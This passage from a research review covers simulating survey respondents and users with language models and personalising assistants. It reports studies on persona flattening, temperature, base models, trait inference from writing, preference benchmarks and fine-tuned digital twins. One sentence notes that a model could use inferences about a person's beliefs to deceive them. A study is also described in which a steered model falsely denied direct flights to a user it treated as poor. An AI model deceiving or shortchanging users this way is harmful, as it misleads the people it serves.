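| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option the same share would score 0.363, so the probabilities for a single answer were less accurate than a guess made without knowing anything about the group. Santurkar and colleagues used such probabilities to study whose opinions models reflect, and Meister and colleagues argue that this method underestimates models' knowledge. The gap between the first two columns is partly due to chance, since even a perfect source of random answers would score 0.115 with only 30 draws.

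On the American opinion questions and the books, GPT-4's stated percentages were more accurate than people's estimates of the same groups' answers (0.204 against 0.250, where lower is better). Meister and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because people are known to misjudge the other political party and nobody would use their guesses as the basis for a survey.

A researcher could ask a model what percentage of people would give each answer, then use a random number generator to turn those percentages into individual answers. This works for one question at a time. But if the draws for each question are independent, the relationships between opinions disappear, and a simulated person may support a gun ban on one question and oppose all gun laws on the next.

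### Demographic labels

The persona could also make simulated people too alike by leading the model to describe a type of person. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, with 3,200 participants and 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in America or what they think about immigration. Others answered some of these questions as they imagined a member of a different group would. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small open models then wrote 100 answers for each identity.

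For some identities, the models' answers were more like outsiders' imitations of the group than like what its members wrote. On the question about life in America, this happened in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people (four models, each with six measures of similarity), 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of the crowds at the border. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, where identity made little difference.

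Wang and colleagues attribute this to how identities appear in training text. People seldom mention their race or disability when they write about something else, so a phrase such as "a person with impaired vision" often comes from someone outside the group writing about it. A name is more often attached to text its owner wrote. When they replaced the label "Black man" or "Black woman" in the prompt with a typically Black name, the answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants, which supports their explanation. Using names helped less for White participants.

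The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every identity and measure. Wang and colleagues sorted each answer into one of five categories, for example by political leaning, and 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically fell into only three. The models often described non-binary life as a struggle to have one's pronouns respected, whereas non-binary participants disagreed about pronouns and used different ones.

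Wang and colleagues attribute this flattening to training that rewards the most likely text, and they expect it to persist in newer models trained the same way. That explanation seems inconsistent with the training penalty, which is lowest when a model matches the real distribution. All four models they tested were post-trained, so their results can't separate the effects of post-training from those of learning from text. Caution about sensitive topics is unlikely to be the whole cause, because one of the four had trained on conversations with moralising answers removed and also showed the flattening.

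The labels can also exaggerate differences between groups while hiding differences within them. In Meister and colleagues' book ratings, 12% of Democrats' answers were "very likely to read", compared with 25% of answers from models told to respond as Democrats. The gap shrank considerably when the prompt included the group's real answers to five similar questions.

Demographic labels aren't a good source of variety, even when variety is the only goal. Murthy and colleagues put different text before each question to make the simulated participants differ, and scrambled, meaningless text made their answers vary more than demographic personas did. Wang and colleagues found that short personas about hobbies and pets, or even star signs, produced at least as wide a range of answers as race or gender did.

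### Personas written by models

A few labels give little information about a person, so many companies and researchers have a model invent the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, using about a million personas from six open models. They began with combinations of age, sex, race and state drawn from American census data. They then had a model add facts such as income and occupation from fixed lists, followed by opinions and leisure interests. In the version that gave the model the most freedom, it wrote a whole description.

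Simulated voters moved further left as a model wrote more of their personas. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas and cast the votes, personas containing only census facts came closest to the real result of the 2024 presidential election, and Democrats won every state when the model wrote the most of each persona. The same drift appeared for the 2016 and 2020 elections, and when one model wrote the personas and another voted. Another model, Yi-34B, leaned right instead.

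The drift went beyond politics. Simulated people with richer personas were more likely to prefer an expensive green car to a cheap ordinary one, a humanities degree to a scientific one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so they couldn't tell whether the richer personas brought the simulated answers closer to those of real people.

One possible reason is that the descriptions became more cheerful as the model wrote more, with many mentions of family, community and pride and few of hardship or failure. A population of contented, community-minded people would plausibly vote and shop differently from the real one.

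The effect of adding detail to a description depends on whether the detail came from the person or from a model. DAPLab's *Digital Twins* (2025), a Columbia University project page that covers this work, attributes the shift to richer descriptions. Richness alone can't be the cause, because Park and colleagues' interviews with real people were far longer and made predictions more accurate.

### Raising the temperature

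The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. A temperature of T raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher values make them more even.

Suppose a post-trained model gives "agree" a probability of 0.98 when the real share is 0.60. Raising the temperature to 1.4 lowers that probability only to about 0.94, and raising it to 2 lowers it to about 0.88. Reaching 0.60 takes a temperature of nearly 10. That may be acceptable when the model only picks a letter, but in a written answer the same setting applies to every word and makes nonsense as likely as an unusual opinion. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 produced gibberish at 1.4, while its answers were still less varied than people's on every measure of meaning.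 Temperature also doesn't change the order of the options, so a model that wrongly ranks "agree" first will do so at any setting.

Adjusting the temperature improved multiple-choice answers much more for some models than for others. In Meister and colleagues' test, it cut GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273, but Llama 3's only from 0.495 to 0.469.

### Using base models

Another option is to use base models instead of post-trained ones, but base models follow instructions poorly. When Sorensen and colleagues described a task without giving examples, fewer than 20% of the base models' outputs were valid answers. Kang and colleagues' tandem models are meant to keep the variety of base models while avoiding these failures. A base model writes several candidate replies, and a post-trained model picks the most fitting one and must copy it word for word, so it can't add its own style.

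On Reddit, the tandem of the Mistral base model, which wrote candidate replies, and Qwen 3, which chose among them, produced the equivalent of 5.4 distinct replies out of 8, with a similarity to human replies of 0.93. Its replies were slightly less varied than the base model's own but more suitable. When Qwen 3 instead chose among replies written by the post-trained Qwen 3, the result was equivalent to 3.1 distinct replies, so the variety came from the base model, not the selection.

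Base models can also write the personas. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) describes Anthology, a method that gives a base model an open prompt such as "Tell me about yourself" and collects the many different life stories it writes. The model then answers demographic questions as the author of each story, which gives a probability for each trait. To simulate a real survey respondent, the researcher picks a story whose author probably has the same traits. If a story's author has a 0.8 probability of being a woman and a 0.5 probability of being in her thirties, the story's match with a 35-year-old woman is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The researcher then puts the chosen story in the prompt before the survey questions.

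Base models given these stories came closer to the distribution of answers in Pew surveys than they did with earlier kinds of persona, including for under-represented groups. Kang later used longer stories written as interviews, and had a post-trained model reject inconsistent passages. The simulated partisans then exaggerated how badly the other party thinks of their side, as real partisans are known to do.

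These stories are invented, like the personas that drifted to the left in Li and colleagues' study. The difference is probably that Li and colleagues used post-trained models, whereas a base model writes in the many voices of its training text, including unhappy ones. This is a guess, because the two studies used different models and questions. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that base models, like assistants, have trouble leaving out knowledge that the simulated person would lack.

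### Training for variety

Sorensen and colleagues instead changed the training. Their method, Spectrum Tuning, fine-tunes a base model on more than 40 data sources in which many answers are possible, such as people's opinions, poems and random numbers. Each training example contains a description of the source followed by answers from it in random order, often all from one person. The model is trained to predict only the answers.

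The model predicts the first answer from the description alone, so it does best by matching its probabilities to the distribution of real answers. It can also use earlier answers to predict each later one, so it learns how far to adjust its expectations to this person or source.

On data sources left out of training, the tuned models matched human distributions better than the base models did in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. They also followed instructions far better than the base models. Given only a description of a task, the tuned Gemma produced about 40 different valid answers in 100 attempts, compared with about 6 for the post-trained version. However, the tuned models did worse than ordinary post-trained models on general tests of ability and often ignored requirements such as a word limit, so they can't fully replace an assistant.

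### The right spread and the right person

None of these remedies gives a model information about which person holds which view, so restoring the spread of answers can make it worse at predicting individuals. If 60 out of 100 people agree with a statement, a model that answers "agree" for everyone gets 60 of them right. A model that assigns 60 "agree" and 40 "disagree" answers at random matches the overall split exactly, but gets only about 52 people right (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52).

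A model can improve its guesses only by learning something about the people. Suppose half of 100 people belong to a group in which 90% agree with a statement, and the other half to one in which 30% do. Guessing each group's majority view now gets 80 people right, but it makes the population look evenly divided. Drawing answers at random in the right proportions within each group gets 70 right on average and keeps the total who agree at about 60. Knowing the groups makes both methods more accurate, but the random one still gets fewer people right while keeping the population realistic.

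Sorensen and colleagues' results show the same separation in real data. For each model, the table shows how far its answers were from the distribution of answers in international surveys, and how often it correctly predicted a person's answer in the World Values Survey after reading 1 to 21 of that person's other answers.

| Model | Distance from the population's answers (0 is perfect) | Individual answers predicted (%) |
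|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, post-trained | 0.270 | 40.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 0.094 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Spectrum Tuning | 0.077 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B, post-trained | 0.274 | 40.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B, base | 0.088 | 41.1 |
| Qwen 3 14B, Spectrum Tuning | 0.090 | 44.3 |

The distance fell by about two thirds or more, but accuracy on individuals rose by only two to four percentage points. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) then builds a separate system on top of Spectrum Tuning to predict individuals.

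The tuned models' confidence in their predictions about a person did become much closer to their actual accuracy. The gap averaged 22 percentage points on these questions for the post-trained Gemma, and less than one after Spectrum Tuning. An assistant with such accurate confidence could use it to decide when to act on its prediction of what someone wants and when to ask them.

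## What assistants infer about real users, and whether they use it

Users ask an assistant their own questions and want different things from its replies. To serve them as individuals, the assistant has to learn something about each user, usually from what they write, and use it to give better replies.

### What people say they want

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 English-speaking online workers from 75 countries and then had them talk to 21 language models. They asked each person to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the model they had rated highest. The 8,011 conversations took place in late 2023, so the models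 are old, but what people want from them has probably changed less than the models have.

In the survey, participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether an assistant should reflect their values, with widely spread ratings that averaged 54. People's survey ratings of a quality's importance were only weakly related to how important they said it was when they preferred a particular reply. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topics, the models or the study's design may partly explain the weak relationship.

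No model suited everyone. In the American sample, even the most popular model had a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared beside three others picked at random, compared with 25% if people had chosen by chance. People's tastes may differ less than this suggests, because the same person might rate the same four replies differently on another day.

The survey also asked people to write instructions for an imaginary assistant in their own words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted all 1,500 answers by the values they mention. These were the most common requests:

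| Request | Share of people (%) |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49 |
| Kindness and friendliness | 23 |
| Usefulness | 22 |
| Politeness | 22 |
| Safety | 21 |
| Answers that are easy to understand | 19 |
| Care, such as admitting uncertainty | 18 |
| Adapting to the user or the situation | 12 |

The answers averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind first. Someone who didn't mention politeness may take it for granted. The sorting also involved judgement. When a second person sorted a tenth of the answers, the two sorters agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

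People who asked for the truth often meant different things by it. Some wanted an assistant to present all sides and let them decide, while others wanted it to rely on experts or peer-reviewed science. A few wanted unpopular claims they thought others were suppressing. An assistant that gives the scientific consensus on a disputed question would satisfy some of these people and annoy others.

People disagreed on other subjects. Of the 15% who mentioned whether an assistant should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 11% who mentioned restrictions on what it may say, 65% wanted them and 23% objected. Many wishes were also conditional, such as that the assistant avoid aggressive language unless the user asks for it.

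An assistant could infer only a little from a user's demographics about which of these things they want. Men were about 13 percentage points less likely than other participants to ask for friendliness, and people with a graduate degree were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked the facts in 50 of the conversations. Of the 12 replies that made factual claims, nine contained at least one error, and in two cases the user preferred the reply with the most errors. One user dismissed accurate answers about COVID-19 vaccines as propaganda. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates how an assistant that learns only from users' choices could become less truthful, even though users request truthfulness most often.

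### What a model can infer from someone's writing

People reveal a good deal about themselves without meaning to. *Language Models Model Us*, a project from MATS (a training programme for AI safety researchers), gave GPT-3.5 Turbo about 300 words from each of several hundred dating profiles written in 2012. The model guessed facts about the writers, and the team checked its guesses against what the writers had said about themselves.

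| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo correct (%) | Always guessing the most common group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 86 | 50 |
| Ethnicity | 82 | 60 |
| Education | 79 | 56 |
| Age (up to 30, or older) | 66 | 53 |
| Sexual orientation | 67 | 93 |

The model could guess gender without obvious clues. When the team left out profiles containing words that revealed it, accuracy fell only from 90% to 88%. On student essays too recent to be in the model's training text, accuracy was still 80%. For sexual orientation, the model did worse than if it had always guessed the most common group, which included 93% of the writers. It must have wrongly placed at least a quarter of all the writers in a minority group.

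GPT-4 Turbo was not clearly better than GPT-3.5 in a brief comparison, but Staab and colleagues (2023) tested more models on Reddit posts and found that larger ones consistently inferred more.

An assistant that guesses correctly in a quiz may not make such guesses in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks it to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used probes to look for these guesses inside an older open model, Llama 2 Chat 13B. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text. If the probe can tell from those numbers alone that a user is, say, over 64, then the numbers contain that information, even if it never appears in the model's replies.

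Chen and colleagues trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on conversations in which language models played the users. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on further conversations of this kind. For these tests, the researchers added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", which might have prompted the model to form a guess. But a second set of probes, which read the model's state right after the user's message, did nearly as well.

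Chen and colleagues then altered the internal numbers to make the model treat a user as, for example, richer or poorer, and this changed its advice. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's status to low, it falsely claimed that there were no direct flights.

They also built a dashboard that displays the model's estimates during a chat, and tried it with 19 people. After six turns of conversation, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Always guessing "an adult woman with a degree" would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 people had degrees, at least 17 were aged 18 to 34, and 11 were women. The estimates improved as the conversations went on, so they were based partly on what people wrote, but a test on such a uniform group can't show how well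 the model tells people apart. Over whole conversations, the estimates were more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%).

The dashboard let people change the estimates and see the effect. Three of them got longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. When one man set his status to low, the model shortened his ten-day Maldives trip to eight days. The model had earlier suggested dresses to the same man because it wrongly inferred that he was a woman, and he would have welcomed advice based on his actual gender.

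Newer models write much more detailed descriptions of people, but they can still contain stereotypes. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, had models from 2025 describe researchers based on their papers. One description suggested, based on "slightly awkward phrasing", that the researcher might not be a native English speaker.

These findings raise privacy concerns. People can choose not to state their age or ethnicity, but they can't easily remove the clues from their writing. Even if a company stores no personal details, its model could still infer them. Seven of Chen and colleagues' 19 participants worried about privacy, and some of them feared that companies would use the estimates for targeted advertising. *Language Models Model Us* adds that a model, or someone using one, could use inferences about what a person is inclined to believe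 to deceive them more easily.

Inferring traits of users is also useful, since an assistant should explain gravity differently to an eight-year-old and to a physics graduate. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which inferences are acceptable and who controls them. Chen and colleagues' participants generally wanted to see the model's estimates of them (6.1 on a 7-point scale) and to be able to correct them (6.0), although several found the estimates uncomfortable to look at.

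### Whether the inferences improve answers

Balepur and colleagues built MyScholarQA, which writes reports on scientific questions, to test whether an assistant gives better answers when it has information about its users. A researcher chooses some papers that reflect their interests. Gemini 2.5 Pro then uses these papers to write a profile made up of short statements about what the researcher knows, how they work and write, who they write for and what positions they hold. Each statement cites passages from the papers.

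When the researcher asks a question, the system proposes ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on a particular method. The researcher can edit or reject any proposal or any statement in the profile. Claude Sonnet 4 then finds relevant papers and writes the report, highlighting the parts that follow from each accepted proposal.

Balepur and colleagues first tested the system without real users, as most developers of personalised assistants do. They used sets of papers by computer scientists in place of users, combined them with 100 questions, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the results. It judged 97% of the profile statements consistent with the cited papers. In more than 90% of comparisons, a judge that had seen the profile chose the tailored proposals over generic ones. The system's reports also beat those of five other systems on three of five measures.

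The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each while they used the system with their own papers and questions. The participants were satisfied with 73% of what they rated. From the remaining 27%, Balepur and colleagues identified nine common kinds of error, none of which their automatic tests had measured:

- In profiles, the most frequent problem was technical language that didn't fit the person's field (28% of complaints). Others were applying something from one paper to all of a person's work (18%), presenting a habit of the whole field as personal (13%), and drawing a contrast that misdescribed the person (12%).
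- Proposals were often so specific that they would have narrowed the report too much (44%), or they strayed from the question (24%).
- Reports were too vague (38%), had the wrong format (25%) or ignored part of an accepted proposal (23%).

The automatic tests might have missed these errors only because nobody had told the judges to look for them. Balepur and colleagues therefore gave four language models a definition of each problem, some examples and everything the user had seen, and had them predict whether the user was satisfied. For each output a user had disliked, the test included two that the same user had liked, so a judge that always predicted satisfaction would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the four did significantly better than that. The result applies to prompted models, and a judge trained on many real users' ratings might do better.

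The 21 participants did not compare the reports with ones written without a profile, so the 73% doesn't show that the profiles made the reports better. In an earlier trial, all five participants, who were computer science students, preferred the personalised reports, but they liked the personalised and generic proposals about equally. There is therefore encouraging but very limited evidence that inferring a user's interests improves answers.

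### Why simulated users miss an assistant's failures

In the automatic tests, each simulated user consisted only of a set of papers. Suppose a researcher once ran a survey, found it a waste of time and never ran another. If a profile based on her papers lists surveys as a method she favours, a judge that compares the profile with her survey paper will probably approve it, and only she will know it is wrong. A simulated user also has no work that depends on the report, so a report too vague to use causes it no problems.

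A longer description of the simulated user would help only if the model playing that user also judged replies as the person would. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence based on 200 conversations, suggests that models often can't do this. The best model at predicting which of two replies people preferred, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 65% of the time. The rankings from five of the eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4, had a slight negative correlation with people's. User simulators trained on real people's messages may be more realistic, but a developer would still need real users to confirm that.

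Such checks are rare. Balepur and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading venue for language research. Eighteen used simulated users, and only two ran studies with the people the system was meant for.

### Missing, unused and misapplied information

An assistant may fail to suit a user because it lacks information. Some of MyScholarQA's users wanted a different format, such as bullet points. Even a stronger model could not have inferred this from a scientist's papers, which reveal little about how they like to read a report, but the system could have asked.

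An assistant can also have the information and not apply it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called PrefEval. A user mentions a preference, such as not liking jazz, talks about other things, and later asks a question whose usual answer would conflict with that preference, such as what to do in New Orleans. Each of the benchmark's 1,000 pairs of preference and question comes in three versions: the user states the preference outright, reveals it by choosing between options, or reveals it in passing while talking about something else.

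The table shows how often three models from 2024 followed a stated preference when they recommended restaurants to travellers. In half of the tests, a sentence before the answer reminded the model to consider the user's preferences but did not repeat them.

| Model | 10 turns later (%) | With reminder (%) | 300 turns later (%) | With reminder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 45 | 2 | 2 |
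| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 91 | 9 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 50 | 98 | 14 | 98 |

After ten turns, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the preference 91% of the time when reminded of it but nearly always ignored it otherwise. It could therefore find the preference in the conversation and use it. After 300 turns, about as much text as a novel, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, probably because they could no longer find the preference. The reminder still worked as well as before for o1-preview.

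Newer models seem better at following preferences when those preferences are easy to find. In *SimGuide* (2026), a study of planning tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the maximum score on 35 of 47 tasks when the prompt included the user's preferences. The tasks differ from PrefEval's, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

Models still struggle with preferences that change over time. On the five-option questions in *HorizonBench* (2026), ten of 25 models, including seven of the eight from OpenAI, scored below the 20% expected from guessing. All 25 did worse when a preference had changed, but only by 2.7 percentage points on average, so outdated information explains little of their difficulty.

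Finally, an assistant can remember a preference and apply it when it shouldn't. PrefEval can't detect this error, because following the preference is always correct in its tests. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight recent models for it, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The test uses pairs of situations in which the user has the same preference and makes the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. GPT-5.5 wrote the pairs, and 1,227 passed a series of checks. The prompt always included the preference, along with 15 other facts about the user.

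In one pair of situations, the user is at a market stall and wants advice on what to order. Their known preference is for single-origin coffee poured by hand, and they drink no other kind. When the user had plenty of credit, Claude Opus 5 sensibly recommended the hand-poured coffee. In the second situation, the user could afford only ordinary coffee from an urn. The model picked the reply recommending the ordinary coffee when given four ready-made replies, but when it wrote its own, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop.

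This was typical. When the models wrote their own answers, they applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs and handled both correctly in only 4% to 18%. When they chose from ready-made replies, they handled both correctly in 24% to 66%.

The scoring of written answers was strict. Lu and colleagues left out answers that offered one option for each situation, which many users would find helpful, and counted even implicit reliance on the preference as a failure when the preference didn't apply. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged the answers. No real users rated them, and some devoted coffee drinkers might well prefer to wait for a better cup.

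*OP-Bench* (2026), another test of assistants with a memory, offers a possible explanation for such errors. It found that memory systems supply facts about the user even when these are irrelevant to the question, and that models then give them too much weight. Lu and colleagues found that cutting the facts in the prompt from 16 to five did not consistently help. Adding an instruction that explained that a preference can be real without being relevant reduced Claude Opus 5's misuse of preferences from 11.5% to 3.6% when it chose from ready-made replies, but had less effect on the answers the models wrote themselves. A simple reminder to follow the user's preferences, which helped so much in PrefEval, could make such errors more common.

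## Training models to predict what a particular person will say or do

Abdel Haq and colleagues suspected that GPT-5.4 gained so little from facts about their participants because its training text rarely shows who wrote it. If so, training models on records that link people to their answers should help. Researchers have tried this with survey answers, ratings, choices in experiments and everyday messages, mostly using small open models.

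### Learning from recorded answers

In supervised fine-tuning, developers show a model a description of a person and a question, then adjust the model's parameters to make the person's real answer more probable. They use the same penalty as in a base model's training. Many projects save computing power with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves nearly all the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

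Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on the answers of whole groups. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 American survey questions and about 70,000 pairs, each linking a group, such as people in the South, to the percentages who chose each answer. The model learns to use those percentages as its probabilities. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

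D = Σ p ln(p / q)

where p is the share of the group that chose an option, q is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all the options. If 60% of a group say "likely" and 40% "unlikely", a model that gives these answers 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. A perfect match gives zero.

Suh and colleagues trained models on Pew surveys, then tested them on other Pew surveys about new topics and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table shows how far the predicted distributions of answers were from the real ones.

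| Prediction | Distance, Pew questions | Distance, General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| A new sample of the same respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The last row shows the practical limit, because even a second sample of real people would differ slightly from the first. Fine-tuning Llama 3 closed about two-fifths of the gap between the best prompt and this limit on the Pew questions, and half of it on the General Social Survey. A fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters also did better than a prompted one with 70 billion. Suh and colleagues report that predictions also improved for groups left out of training. They recommend using the predictions to test a draft survey or decide which groups to over-sample, but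 not to replace respondents.

### Groups or individual raters

A model may get better at predicting groups without learning anything about individuals. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Beyond Demographics*, using 147,297 ratings of short texts by 2,614 people in the United States. The raters judged how intimate or positive a tweet was, how offensive a Reddit comment was, how polite an email was, or whether a chatbot conversation was safe. Orlikowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating from the text alone, from the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education, from the text and an identification number for the rater, or from all of these together.

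When the test used new texts but raters the model had seen in training, the demographic facts improved predictions a little and the identification number improved them much more. Giving the model both made no substantial difference compared with the number alone. When the test used raters the model had not seen, nothing did meaningfully better than the text alone. A new rater's number can't help, but the demographic facts should have helped if the model had learned how people of a certain age or education tend to rate texts.

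Orlikowski and colleagues explained the improvement by comparing raters whose combination of facts was unique with raters who shared theirs with many others. Almost all of the improvement came from the unique raters. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can use it to memorize how she rates. A developer who tested the model only on raters from its training data would wrongly conclude that it understood demographic groups.

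Models trained with identification numbers also came closer to the real distribution of ratings on texts that divided the raters, because they had learned from people who disagreed. These findings may depend on the data. Fleisig and colleagues (2023) had found the reverse in a related task, where demographic facts improved predictions and identification numbers made them worse.

The difference in subject matter probably explains much of the difference from Suh and colleagues' results. American groups differ in their average political opinions, and averaging over a group removes the differences between its members. Ratings of politeness or intimacy seem to vary mostly within groups, so four demographic facts are of little use for predicting them.

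### New experiments and new questions

Binz and colleagues (2025) applied fine-tuning to psychology with Centaur, the successor to their model of gambling choices. They trained it on ten million choices from 160 experiments, according to *ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction* (Bissa, Vyas and Jain, 2026) summarises the main objection, made by Namazova and colleagues (2025), that doing well on a task overall does not make Centaur a faithful substitute for an individual participant.

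Kolluri and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments in a dataset called SocSci210. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B on 170 of the experiments and kept 40 for testing. They trained one version directly on the recorded answers and another with preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. For each version, Ahn and colleagues measured how much of people's deviations from the average answer to an item the model explained.

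| Model | Variance in deviations explained, training experiments (%) | Variance explained, new experiments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, trained on recorded answers | 7.57 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5, preference optimisation | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini, not fine-tuned | 1.50 | 1.77 |

Both versions learned something about people's answers in the training experiments, but little or none of it carried over to new experiments. There, they did no better than an ordinary small model that had never trained on the data, apart from a difference of 0.06 points. The figures in the last column are the relevant ones for a researcher who wants to simulate an experiment before running it.

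### More varied but less accurate

Fine-tuning can make predictions of individuals worse. Ahn and colleagues compared two sets of digital twins before and after fine-tuning. The first set came from Peng and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on their participants' earlier survey answers and used it to predict the same people's answers in new studies. The second came from Toubia and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on the records of 500 people and used it to predict other people's answers.

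| | GPT-4.1, before | GPT-4.1, after | GPT-4.1-mini, before | GPT-4.1-mini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-by-item signal recovered (points) | 4.31 | 1.71 | 5.67 | 0.52 |
| Correlation between predicted and real item means | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Average error in item means (points out of 100) | 8.6 | 20.3 | 11.5 | 11.8 |

In the GPT-4.1 twins, fine-tuning also raised the spread of predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the spread can improve while the predictions get worse. Suppose four people's answers to a question differ from the item mean by +20, +10, −10 and −20. One model predicts +4, +2, −2 and −4. Its predictions have only a fifth of the human spread, but they correlate perfectly with the answers. A second model predicts +20, −20, +10 and −10. It has exactly the human spread, but its correlation with the answers is 0.3, so it explains only 9% of their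 variance. The person-by-item signal depends on matching predictions to the right people, which the spread does not measure.

Ahn and colleagues used GPT-4.1 predictions made at a temperature of zero, where a model picks its most likely answer, so random sampling is unlikely to have caused the extra spread. The tuned model's predictions probably varied more with details in people's records, but in ways that did not match how those people differed. Spectrum Tuning, which also trains models to give varied answers, did slightly improve predictions of individuals.

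Two examples don't show that fine-tuning always does this, and Toubia and colleagues tuned their model only lightly. The starting model can also matter. Bissa and colleagues, who work at a company that simulates app users, trained two models on the same 13,796 examples of people's reasons for their actions. Qwen3-VL 8B reached a similarity of 0.78 to the real reasons. Gemma 4 26B reached 0.44, slightly below the 0.48 that GPT-5.5 reached without this training.

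### Correcting twins after they answer

Toubia and colleagues' fine-tuned twins had still learned something useful. *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct twins' answers without changing the model. The method suits a common problem in market research, where a company has its customers' answers to old questions but nobody's answer to a new one.

Suppose a film studio wants to predict how its customers would rate a new film, and their digital twins have rated both the new film and an old one. Among the twins, each extra star for the old film goes with half a star more for the new one. A real customer who rated the old film two stars above average should rate the new one about a star above average, whatever rating that customer's own twin gave. SYN-DIGITS does this with hundreds of old questions at once. Its most reliable version is a ridge regression, which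 learns from the twins how much weight to give each old question and applies those weights to the real person's answers.

The twins therefore don't have to be right about individuals, as long as their answers to different questions are related in the same way as people's answers. Fan and colleagues prove that the prediction error shrinks as the numbers of people, questions and simulated answers grow, under two conditions. Any linear relationship among the twins' underlying average answers must also hold among people's, and the prediction must draw a little on many old questions rather than heavily on a few.

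They tested this on 500 people's film ratings, with GPT-4.1-mini playing the twins. The twins' own predictions had an average correlation across people of 0.349. Adding the person's real ratings of the other test films to the prompt raised it to 0.406, while using the same ratings in the regression raised it to 0.516. The model evidently captured how tastes in films go together better than it could apply that information to one person.

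On Twin-2K-500, the best correction improved all 13 kinds of twin. It raised the correlation for Toubia and colleagues' fine-tuned twins from 0.058, the lowest of the 13, to 0.299, the highest. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model how answers relate to each other but made its direct predictions worse.

SYN-DIGITS needs each person's real answers to the old questions but, unlike Ahn and colleagues' regression, it doesn't need other people's real answers to the new one. For a new customer who has answered nothing, Fan and colleagues reverse the method. They find the combination of other twins that best reproduces the new customer's twin, then combine the real answers of the people those twins represent. This raised correlations by 18% to 176% for six kinds of twin from Twin-2K-500.

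### Rewarding the meaning of a reply

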